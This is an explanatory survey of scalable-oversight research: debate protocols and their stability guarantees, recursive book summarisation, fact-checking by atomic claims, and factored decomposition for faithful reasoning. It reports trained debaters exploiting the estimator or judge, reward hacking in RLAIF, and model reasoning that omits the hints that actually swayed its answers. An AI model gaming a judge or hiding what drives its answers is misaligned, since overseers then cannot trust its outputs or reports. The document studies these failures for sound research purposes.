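Alice then has to pick a range. Imagine that the judge could rule on it immediately. If she says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that it is too high does no better. Splitting the range again doesn't help her either, because Bob can spread his uncertainty over the new pieces in the same way.

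Real arguments rarely come with such convenient probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that needs only moderately more computing than hers and gives probabilities she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. But the proof needs the right answers to construct Bob's strategy, so it shows that the strategy exists without giving a practical way to find it. The bound on Bob's computing also grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim in a step. Ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion, so the result is useful only when Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

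### Why some true claims lose

Suppose instead that Alice is honest. Her number is prime, and she again says that none of the ten ranges contains a factor. A dishonest Bob can repeat what he said about RSA-2048, that exactly one range contains a factor and he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, when the correct figure is 100%, so he is off by only ten percentage points per range. If he spreads the error over ten parts again in the next round, it shrinks to one point, and a third split reduces it to a tenth of a point. When the judge finally rules, Alice gains almost nothing, much as she did when she was lying.

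The protocol therefore guarantees that honesty pays only if Alice can find a stable decomposition. In a stable decomposition, small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim. Formally, suppose that Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable if the resulting error about the claim is always at most

ρ × ε.

Bob's lie about the ten ranges has ε = 0.1 and an error of 1 about the claim, so ρ is at least 10.

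When ρ is small, a dishonest Bob can't shrink his errors as quickly. If he starts with a lie, either the judge eventually contradicts him or he returns to the truth and contradicts his own earlier figure. Each round is worth ρ times as much as the round before, so what Alice gains then outweighs anything she lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that when decompositions are unstable, the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones and rejects both. They think the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If an honest Alice has no stable argument, people miss a correct answer, but a dishonest Alice still gains nothing.

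The first version of the paper defined stability using errors in Bob's conditional probability for one subclaim given the others, which made the main theorem incorrect. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using the overall probability of each subclaim.

### Checking one subclaim at random

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The debaters agree beforehand on an aggregation rule, the depth of the tree and a limit on how fragile a step may be. Each round then has three parts:

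1. Alice splits her current claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. If her answers don't yield her claim under the aggregation rule, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. If it is over the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice's answer to it becomes the claim for the next round.

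At the bottom of the tree, a human judges the one remaining claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer, and otherwise Bob wins.

Bob only has to understand how the subclaims support the claim, not judge whether they are true, so it doesn't matter that a flaw is hard to find.

### Measuring fragility

The measure of fragility is called fractional block sensitivity, and Li and colleagues write it as ρ. To define it, call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them at once would reverse the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that for every subclaim the blocks containing it have a total weight of at most 1. Then ρ is the largest total weight that all the blocks together can have:

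ρ = max Σ w_B, where for every subclaim i, the sum of w_B over all blocks B that contain i is at most 1.

This is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the limits are simple sums. It measures how many ways of overturning the conclusion can be included together without relying too much on any one subclaim.

For example, suppose a claim is true if at least two of three subclaims are true, and Alice says that all three are. Any two wrong answers would overturn the claim, so each of the three pairs is a sensitive block. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so giving every pair a weight of ½ brings each subclaim to its limit of 1. The total weight is then 1.5, the maximum possible.

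Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, which has the same solution. Here, the dual gives a weight tᵢ of zero or more to each subclaim instead of each block. Every sensitive block must contain subclaims with a total weight of at least 1, and the aim is to make the overall total as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where for every sensitive block B, the sum of tᵢ over the subclaims in B is at least 1.

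In the example, a weight of ½ for each subclaim gives every pair a total of 1, and the overall total is again 1.5.

These weights tell Bob what to check. He picks subclaim i with probability

pᵢ = tᵢ / ρ.

If Alice's claim is false, some of her answers must be wrong, and correcting all of them would reverse her conclusion. Her wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block. Bob doesn't know which answers are wrong, but their weights add up to at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, this probability is at least two-thirds.

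The ρ in the definition of stability is the same quantity. It determines how small a dishonest Bob can make his errors in prover-estimator debate while still getting the conclusion completely wrong, and how often an honest Bob picks a false subclaim in the newer protocol.

### Two thirds of the papers

Li and colleagues explain the protocol with a claim that people would accept if most published papers in a field supported it. Each subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the claim. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is at least 50, and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that Alice is wrong about it is at least 17/66, or slightly more than one in four, so ρ is about 4.

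If Alice instead says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about only one. Bob then has a one in 50 chance of picking it, and the only way to be sure is to check all 50. The value of ρ falls quickly as the majority grows:

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest she must be wrong about if there is no majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
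| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

With a limit of 4, Alice can't use a majority of 50 or 55, even if she has counted correctly.

All-or-nothing arguments are the most fragile. If a claim needs all q of its subclaims to be true, one wrong answer overturns it, so every subclaim is a sensitive block on its own. Each block can have a weight of 1, for a total of q. The dual also gives each subclaim a weight of 1, so Bob picks one with equal probability and has a 1/q chance of finding a single false one. An argument that needs all 99 papers therefore has ρ = 99. Ought's weakest-link rule treats every argument this way.

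The difference grows with depth. If Alice splits every claim into 99 subclaims for three levels, the tree has about 970,000 (99³) claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every step, a single run still has at least a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of catching a false root claim.

An argument with a low ρ can still be hard to check. Four subclaims that must all be true, like the ones about Tenerife, also have ρ = 4, but three levels of them have only 64 claims at the bottom, so random checks save nothing. An argument that repeatedly splits into two necessary halves has a ρ of only 2, but getting from a million numbers to one takes 20 splits, and the chance of catching an error in one run is then about one in a million.

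### What Li and colleagues prove

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim and find a decomposition that stays within the limit at every step. If her root claim is false, Bob catches her in a given run with a probability of at least

1/ρᵈ,

where d is the depth. This holds whatever she does, so the debaters can repeat the protocol until they are confident. With ρ = 4 and a depth of three, about 290 runs catch a false claim 99% of the time. In general, the number of runs grows in proportion to ρᵈ × log n, where n is the length of the question, and the chance of missing a false claim then becomes very small as n grows. Each run needs one human judgment.

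Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same tree if it learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. Whatever plan Bob and the judge use to decide what to check, Alice's errors could lie in a sensitive block that the plan rarely reaches. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε, they need at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

verdicts between them. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and a depth of three, that is at least 58. The total includes verdicts that Bob merely predicts, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, in which a person gives very few verdicts but the debaters have to work through the whole argument.

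### How the guarantees differ

Prover-estimator debate gives a guarantee that holds on average. Over many questions, Alice earns most by answering correctly, but the judge's payoff on any one question only imperfectly indicates whether her answer was right. The newer protocol gives a worst-case guarantee, so the 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false claim applies to every question.

The two protocols also rest on different assumptions about how the debaters respond to each other. In the newer protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that following the rules honestly is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best response. Bob's best probabilities may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating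 Bob several times for each update to Alice during training.

A reader of the 2025 announcement asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the RSA-2048 example, she could always pick a range without a factor, say that Bob's 90% is too low, and gain 0.1. Irving replied that the protocol assumes the two debaters know the same things, for example because they are copies of one model. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against. This advantage doesn't help her in the newer protocol, because she can't influence Bob's random choice once she has given her answers.

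Bob only does a calculation and makes random choices, so the protocol may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, have a single model prove its answer to a checker, because they doubt that two models will have equal abilities or that one of them will be truthful. If changing a small share ε of the human verdicts can never change the answer, the checker can spot-check them, and in one version of the method it needs only about 1/ε verdicts. Their method requires a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice split up the problem as the debate goes on.

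### A judge who never changes their mind

Both recursive protocols model the judge as an oracle that gives a fixed yes or no to every question. Ought's judges did not fit this model, because they disagreed widely about the same few sentences.

Random mistakes matter because the newer protocol needs many runs. Suppose a judge wrongly contradicts an honest Alice 1% of the time. If one loss is enough to reject her claim, it has about a 95% chance of being rejected within 290 runs. The weakest-link rule has the same problem with large trees.

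The debaters could count losses instead. An honest Alice would lose 1% of the runs, while a dishonest Alice with the same judge could lose as little as 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with 99% reliability would take roughly 1,500 runs, and someone would have to know how often the judge errs. Chen and colleagues suggest reducing the judge's errors by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

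More verdicts don't help if everyone makes the same mistake. In theory, the right answer to the root question is whatever follows from the judge's verdicts on all the claims at the bottom of the tree. The protocols find that answer without having the judge check every claim, but it is only as good as those verdicts. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. He thought Alice could exploit this, since she writes the subclaims and chooses among them. Irving agreed that a systematic bias can make the method unsafe even if the judge checks the whole tree. He was particularly concerned about people using such methods to judge AI safety research, because they like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

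### Agreeing on what would settle the claim

The guarantees also assume that a claim is true whenever all its subclaims are true. The debaters agree on a simple aggregation rule in advance, and people must be able to easily verify that it fits each decomposition. The rule may reject valid decompositions that are hard to verify, but it must never accept one with true subclaims and a false claim.

This rules out by assumption the gaps that Ought's judges most often missed, such as the one in the argument about the film banned in China. Checking one subclaim at random wouldn't have exposed that gap, because the problem was how the subclaims fitted together.

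The example of the papers has a similar weakness. If 40 of the 66 supporting papers use the same faulty data, Bob can catch the error by checking one of them, provided the judge can recognise bad data. But if the papers are all sound but studied the wrong population, a majority of them may be poor evidence for the claim. Checking individual papers won't reveal that, because the debaters accepted the majority rule before they started.

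Independence mattered more directly to the first version of prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, because a majority vote can tolerate errors in individual pieces. They also asked whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, develops this worry, though its author doesn't work on debate and nobody who does had checked the argument.

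### Which arguments can tolerate errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust any argument that relies on many imprecise judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. This is sensible advice about evidence for a drug, where a claim shouldn't depend on the 50th of 99 studies. It is less helpful when a small flaw in the subject itself can change the answer. If one misplaced comma can ruin a contract, the claim that the contract is sound depends on every passage, however the argument is presented.

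Mathematical proofs are similar, because one false step can invalidate everything after it. Barnes pointed out in the discussion that the stability condition excludes such proofs, along with any other argument in which errors can accumulate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the important problems either depend on exact steps or rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Debaters could then write the exact parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use debate for the rest.

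Jacob Pfau suggested a test that doesn't fit neatly into either group. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether the proof uses some other theorem, while the judge can't see it. The dishonest debater can offer another correct proof, so verifying the proofs doesn't settle the question. The debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

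### Barnes's reply

Barnes praised the technical work behind prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment. The 2026 version kept the title, though its summary says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

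Pfau asked Barnes why she wasn't more impressed. Barnes replied that she didn't think the protocol solves the examples in her original report. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but they also reject honest arguments that look the same.

She saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. It might rarely arise in practice, for instance if honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. Or a protocol might detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would quickly find any flaw, as mathematicians would in the proof behind the primality test.

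The protocol of October 2026 doesn't provide this second kind of solution. It treats a fragile argument the same way whether or not the debaters understand it, and the lower bound shows that better random checks won't overcome this limit. Li and colleagues suggest that a stronger protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or might use information about human judgment beyond its verdicts. They don't have such a protocol, and they think it implausible that anyone could use the internal workings of human judgment in the way that classical proof methods use those of a computer program.

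### What experiments there are

Nobody appears to have tried either protocol with human judges. Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to set as high a standard of accuracy as her team's physics debates did. Irving agreed, and said that experiments since the original work had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments.

Guan and Hou (2026) ran the one direct test with models. In *When Debate Fails*, they trained agents to play prover-estimator games and found that the agents didn't settle on honest play. Instead, the agents either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or adopted strategies that conveyed no useful information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes play at equilibrium, but it suggests that ordinary training may not reach that equilibrium. Li and colleagues expect training to be more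 stable when honesty is a dominant strategy, though they report no experiments.

Simpler debates have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one copy of a model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and in one version the first replies. A fixed language model then judges the exchange. A later paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reviews the evidence and reports that this training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, compared with training without a debate. It also cites an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the two- and three-turn debates, the judge saw a complete solution and nobody followed a disputed subclaim down a tree of further subclaims, so the results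 don't show whether debaters can find stable arguments or whether people can judge the last claim on its own.

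## Summarising and fact-checking long texts in pieces

Outside debate, people have judged long texts in pieces on a large scale. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarise novels with the help of people who hadn't read them. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the work as a test of ways to supervise AI on tasks whose results are hard or slow for people to evaluate.

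### Summaries of summaries

The model was a version of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. It then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until only one summary was left. A typical book needed four levels:

| Level | What the labeller reads | Longest summary allowed | Tasks per book |
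|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | about 200 |
| 2 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 1 | 192 tokens | about 20 |
| 3 | up to 8 summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | about 3 |
| 4 | the summaries from level 3 | 384 tokens | 1 |

Paid labellers supplied the training material by writing summaries for some tasks and choosing the better of the model's summaries for others. They could also see summaries of the preceding text for context. At level 4, a labeller read a few pages of summaries instead of the book.

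This saved a lot of time. Labellers needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

The labellers judged whether a summary was accurate and coherent and covered the important points, but they compared it only with the text it directly summarised. A labeller at level 2 didn't check whether the dozen summaries from level 1 were faithful to the book.

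### Ratings by people who had read the books

Wu and colleagues tested the finished model on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in its training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. Some human summaries got the same ratings, but human summaries were significantly better on average.

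The ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than those for the tasks at any single level. A summary can be faithful to the text it summarises even when that text is wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A labeller at the next level has no reason to doubt the proposal. Under the instructions, the labeller should rate a summary that repeats the mistake as accurate and one that mentions a dance as inaccurate.

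Omissions also carry over into higher-level summaries, because a labeller working from the summaries below can't know what they left out. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues were particularly concerned about details in mystery novels that turn out to matter only later, and about love or resentment that builds up through many small signs. Each sign may be too minor for a chapter summary even when the feeling is a major theme of the book. The film reviewer's paragraph about Ruth's bad day was a smaller example of this.

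The tree does make some errors easier to trace. A person who doubts the marriage proposal can follow it down to the original passage, but they can't trace the missing presidency this way because the summary has no sentence about it.

Wu and colleagues also found that the summaries often read like lists of events instead of coherent accounts. More training at the top level could in theory fix this, but models trained on every level did no better than models trained only on the opening of each book (the first dozen or so passages and the one summary that combined them). Poor summaries from lower levels may have been part of the reason, because labellers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues also couldn't rule out a bug in their training code.

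The researchers would have liked labellers to consult the original text whenever a summary was confusing or contradictory, but this would have complicated the software and made the labellers' task harder, and the model could not have read much more text anyway. A small trial suggests another remedy, which is to give the model a question about the book along with every piece of text, so that the lower-level summaries keep the information needed at the top. The final summary then answered 29 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. However, the model has to go through the whole book again for each new question.

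### Models that can read a whole book

The 2021 method is now mainly of historical interest as a way to write summaries, because later models can process a whole book at once. A model given the full chapter can identify the invitation as one to a dance. But long inputs still cause problems. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that, on book-length texts, reasoning models made more faithful statements than general models but left out more of the important content.

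Someone checking a summary of a book can spend 12 hours reading the book, judge the summary in pieces, or ask another model to check it. *LongNovel* (2026) tests the last option. Each model gets up to about 100,000 tokens of a novel and a summary, and has to say whether the summary contains errors. Models are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on sound and faulty summaries, so guessing scores 0.5. At 100,000 tokens, the best single model scored 0.83, which means it misjudged about one summary in six. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.67. Newer models may do better.

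*LongNovel* also tests checking in pieces. A program cut each summary into short segments and matched each one with excerpts from the novel. A model judged the segments, and the weakest-link rule combined its verdicts. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v3 fell from 0.67 to 0.50, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.2 went from 0.74 to 0.75. DeepSeek-v3 probably fell because a less accurate model makes more mistakes per segment, and the rule lets a single mistake decide the verdict. When the model could read everything, splitting the work harmed DeepSeek-v3 and made almost no difference to GPT-5.2. Splitting may still be necessary when the judge is a person.

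### Splitting an answer into single facts

Like book summaries, long answers from language models are hard for people to check, and a single answer may contain dozens of factual claims. The usual method is to have a model split the answer into single facts, check each against a reliable source, and combine the results. FActScore, a well-known version, reports the share of facts that the source supports. This is much more lenient than the weakest-link rule, since a medical answer with 49 correct facts and one dangerously wrong dose would still score 98%.

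Most sentences need some rewriting before anyone can check them separately. Suppose an answer says, "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. She won the second alone." A judge who sees only the second sentence doesn't know who "she" is or what she won. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a procedure with five steps, all carried out by a language model:

1. Split each sentence into single facts.
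2. Replace pronouns and incomplete names.
3. Restore missing relations of time, cause and comparison.
4. Add background that the sentence takes for granted.
5. Revise anything that is still too vague to check.

The sentence might become "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize alone." It could also become "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, alone in 1911", which is easier to look up but adds two facts. If the model wrote 1912 by mistake, the judge would reject a statement that was correct in the original answer. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) therefore argue that a fact should stand alone but contain as little added information as possible. In a related approach, *TriQua* (2026) stores each fact as a simple statement with qualifiers attached.

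The model that splits the answer can also alter it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found that when the instructions let a model check facts against its own knowledge, it sometimes wrote claims that contradicted the text it was splitting. With neutral instructions, this happened in only 0.2% to 0.5% of claims. A model may silently correct an error, so that the judge approves a fact the answer never stated. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, their model still turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort.

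Even a carefully rewritten claim can lack details that a judge needs. "Crime fell by a tenth", for example, has no pronouns to replace, but it leaves out which crimes, where and over what period. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 121 works on formal methods in fact-checking, that replacing references doesn't supply these details, and that the field has no criterion for deciding when a rewritten claim is correct.

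Checking claims separately can also miss errors when two people share a name. An answer might state that Michael Jordan won six basketball championships and is a leading researcher in machine learning. A judge can find good evidence for each claim, because two famous people have that name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) found that language models write paragraphs that mix up people or things in this way, and that FActScore scores these paragraphs too highly. When Chiang and Lee corrected the measure for ambiguous names, the scores of four widely used models fell by more than 10%.

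### Three true sentences and a false cause

Mistaken identity at least makes the answer as a whole false. A text can also mislead when every sentence is true of the right person. Here is an invented example:

- The town cut its bus service.
- Anna lost her job.
- Anna moved in with her sister.

Anna lost her job in January and moved in with her sister in February, and the town didn't cut the buses until June. But most readers of the text would conclude that she lost her job because she could no longer get to work. If three judges each check one sentence, all three will correctly call their sentence true, so no aggregation rule that uses only those verdicts can reject the text.

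The problem shows up when judges are also asked whether the events happened in the order the text suggests. They can answer this in pieces too. If each event came before the next one in the list, the whole order is right, so a text with 20 events needs only 19 questions about neighbouring pairs.

Asking about order isn't always enough. Suppose the town cut the buses in December, and Anna lost her job in January because her employer went bankrupt. The order is now right, but the implied cause is still wrong. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) has a similar example about a couple who fight and then break up. If John had decided to leave Marilyn before the fight, a sentence implying that the fight caused the breakup is misleading, even though it fits the facts.

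A better question is "What would a reader conclude about why Anna lost her job, and does the evidence support it?" This works for both versions of the story, but it is harder to divide among judges because a reader may see a causal link between any two events, and 20 events form 190 pairs. Someone has to notice which links matter. In a debate, the opponent can do this by using the question about the whole round.

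### Testing fact-checkers with rearranged stories

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test set called MontageLie from misleading texts of this kind. In one of their stories, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. In the misleading version, Amy's outing with John comes first and seems to provoke the violence.

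The test set has 1,303 items, each based on a television transcript or a literary text and a correct summary of it. A language model listed the events in the summary in chronological order. A program shuffled them, and the model then wrote a new summary, adding one event at a time as if each had happened after the last. Zheng and colleagues measured the shuffling by the share of event pairs in the wrong order:

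share of pairs reversed = reversed pairs / (n(n − 1)/2),

where n is the number of events. In the first version of Anna's story, the buses wrongly come before both the job and the move, so two of the three pairs are reversed. The easiest lies in MontageLie reverse 80% to 90% of pairs, and the hardest reverse only 5% to 15%. The test set also retells the true and false summaries in other ways, for example with flashbacks, because an honest text doesn't have to tell events in the order they happened.

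Each score below is the percentage chance that a method rates a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 50.

| Method | How it reads the summary | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | one fact at a time | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | one sentence at a time | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | whole | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
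| DoveScore | one fact at a time, plus the order of events | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected when the true and false summaries contain the same events. It used GPT-4o mini to check each fact, and the same model did about 14 points better when it read the whole summary at once.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is DoveScore, which multiplies the share of events that are correct by an order score, which is 1 minus the share of pairs reversed. In the first version of Anna's story, all three events are correct but the order score is 1/3, so the text gets about 33% instead of 100%. Facts that don't depend on order, such as the number of hearts an octopus has, count separately. The average of 65.3 shows that asking about order helps a lot compared with FActScore, but also that a model still often gets the order of events wrong when it has to work it out from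 a long source.

GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, but work from 2026 finds related weaknesses in other models. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 14 models tested usually accepted rumours that the true statements they were shown didn't establish, and that neither a majority vote nor a further model reviewing the evidence solved the problem. In *MisleadQA* (2026), true information that didn't apply to the question led models to a wrong answer on, on average, 29% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. Excluding one especially susceptible model, the other five averaged 21%.

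A little context may not be enough to spot what is wrong with a claim. *RCMN* (2026) gave models a claim and a brief description of its context. The models could often tell how readers would interpret the claim, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when it did so by leaving something out.

### People as judges of rearranged stories

The judges in all of these tests of misleading texts were models. Only the study by Wu and colleagues shows what happens when people judge pieces of a long text, and it concerns summaries with honest mistakes. None of these studies measured how often people accept a misleading text when they see one fact at a time. But when every fact is true, the result hardly depends on who judges, since even a perfect judge would accept each one.

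It is less clear how well people would answer the extra question about order or cause, because the people who checked summaries for MontageLie and *LongNovel* had a correct version to compare with, and someone checking a real answer does not. For MontageLie, two people compared a sample of 200 false summaries with the correct ones and found that the meaning had changed in 96% to 100% of them, depending on the difficulty level. For *LongNovel*, two people saw a sound and a faulty summary side by side, along with the source, and reached an agreement score of 0.90.

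## Language models that answer each sub-question separately

A model can split a question into sub-questions, answer them, and build its final answer from the sub-answers, whereas fact-checkers split up an answer after a model has written it. Anyone who doubts the final answer can then read the sub-answers, but this helps only if the model used them. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models rely more on their written steps when they answer each sub-question without seeing the rest of the problem.

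### One context or several

A model's context is the text it can see while it writes. The study compared three ways of using it:

- In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning in one pass and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model also works in one pass, but writes its reasoning as a series of sub-questions and sub-answers.
- In factored decomposition, the model writes sub-questions, answers each in a fresh context that doesn't contain the original question, and then combines the sub-answers.

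In one of the examples used to teach the model factored decomposition, the task is to choose the maiden name of a basketball player's wife. The question identifies the player only as the holder of the NBA's all-time scoring record. The choices are James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor.

1. The model reads the question and the choices. It writes the sub-questions "Which NBA player has the all-time scoring record?", "Who is the wife of [answer 1]?" and "What is the maiden name of [answer 2]?"
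2. A fresh context receives only the first sub-question, and the model answers "LeBron James".
3. The model puts that name into the second sub-question. Another fresh context receives "Who is the wife of LeBron James?", and the answer is "Savannah James". The last sub-question gets the answer "Brinson" in the same way.
4. The model sees the original question again, with the choices and all the sub-answers, and picks Brinson.

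The gaps for missing answers work much like the pointers in Ought's Patchwork. The context that produces "Brinson" contains nothing about basketball or the four choices.

### Testing whether the reasoning matters

Radhakrishnan and colleagues call a model's stated reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong, as when a model believes that the wrong player holds a scoring record and answers accordingly. Reasoning that looks perfect can also be unfaithful, if the model chose its answer for other reasons.

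Nobody could observe the model's actual reasoning directly, so the researchers changed something and checked how the answer was affected. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base model as Claude 1.3.

One test cut the model's reasoning short. If the model gives the same answer after reading only the first of five steps, the other four probably had little influence on it. Another test inserted an error into a random step and let the model continue from there, to see whether its answer changed.

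They also added a misleading hint, in which the user says a particular wrong choice seems right but asks what the model thinks. If accuracy falls and the written reasoning never mentions the suggestion, the reasoning leaves out part of why the model answered as it did. In a subtler version, the right answer to every example in the instructions was "A".

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one pass | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
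|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a misleading hint | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy lost when every example had the answer "A" | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | none (a gain of 2.1) |

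Hiding the context lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% when it was given examples but wrote no reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from chain of thought. Some of the loss probably came from badly written sub-questions. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and repeated it.

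With a misleading hint, factored decomposition becomes more accurate than chain of thought. Subtracting the losses in the table leaves them at 72.6% and 64.7%, respectively. On these figures, separate contexts give better overall accuracy if more than about 35% of questions have a wrong hint.

Separate contexts explain only some of the differences. Even without them, writing the reasoning as sub-questions tripled the effect of an inserted error, but it made the model more vulnerable to the hint. The instructions also differed. In factored decomposition, the model was told that the sub-answers were definitely correct and that it should defer to them. In the other methods, it was only asked for the most likely answer given the reasoning. Some of the 33.6% may therefore be due to the instruction to defer.

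Even 33.6% is low, because the researchers estimated that over two-thirds of the altered samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. The model must have kept its original answer in at least about half of those cases.

### How a hint gets through

When the model answers "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" in a fresh context, the user's hint can't influence it because the hint isn't in that context. But the hint is still in the context of the model that writes the sub-questions.

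Suppose the user in this example suggests Alcindor. Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who held the scoring record before James, was born with that surname, so the model might ask "What was Kareem Abdul-Jabbar's surname at birth?" A fresh context correctly answers "Alcindor", and this sub-answer seems to support the hint. A judge who saw only that sub-question would have no reason to object.

The wording of sub-questions can lead to a wrong answer even without a hint from the user. One real question in the study was "When should you watch out for vampires?", and the right choice was that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. The model began its sub-questions with "According to common folklore and mythology". The sub-answers were that vampires don't exist, that they are active at night, and that the moon affects them. A later sub-question, about when to watch out for vampires given all this, got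 the answer "During a new moon". The model's final choice was "in dark places". The first sub-answer supported the right choice, but the other sub-questions were worded as if vampires existed.

The hint can also return when the model combines the sub-answers, because the model then sees the original question again. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes such a hint as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written reasoning. Factored decomposition removes the shortcut from the sub-answers but not from the last step. According to *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), giving the last call the reasoning but no other information from which it could solve the task would remove the shortcut there too, because the reasoning must then have helped cause the answer.

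A program can easily delete the hint when it is a separate sentence. Removing it is harder when the misleading detail is part of the question itself, such as a person's ethnicity in a question about whether they committed a crime. The study's 9.2-point loss doesn't show how much of the hint's effect came through the sub-questions and how much through the last step.

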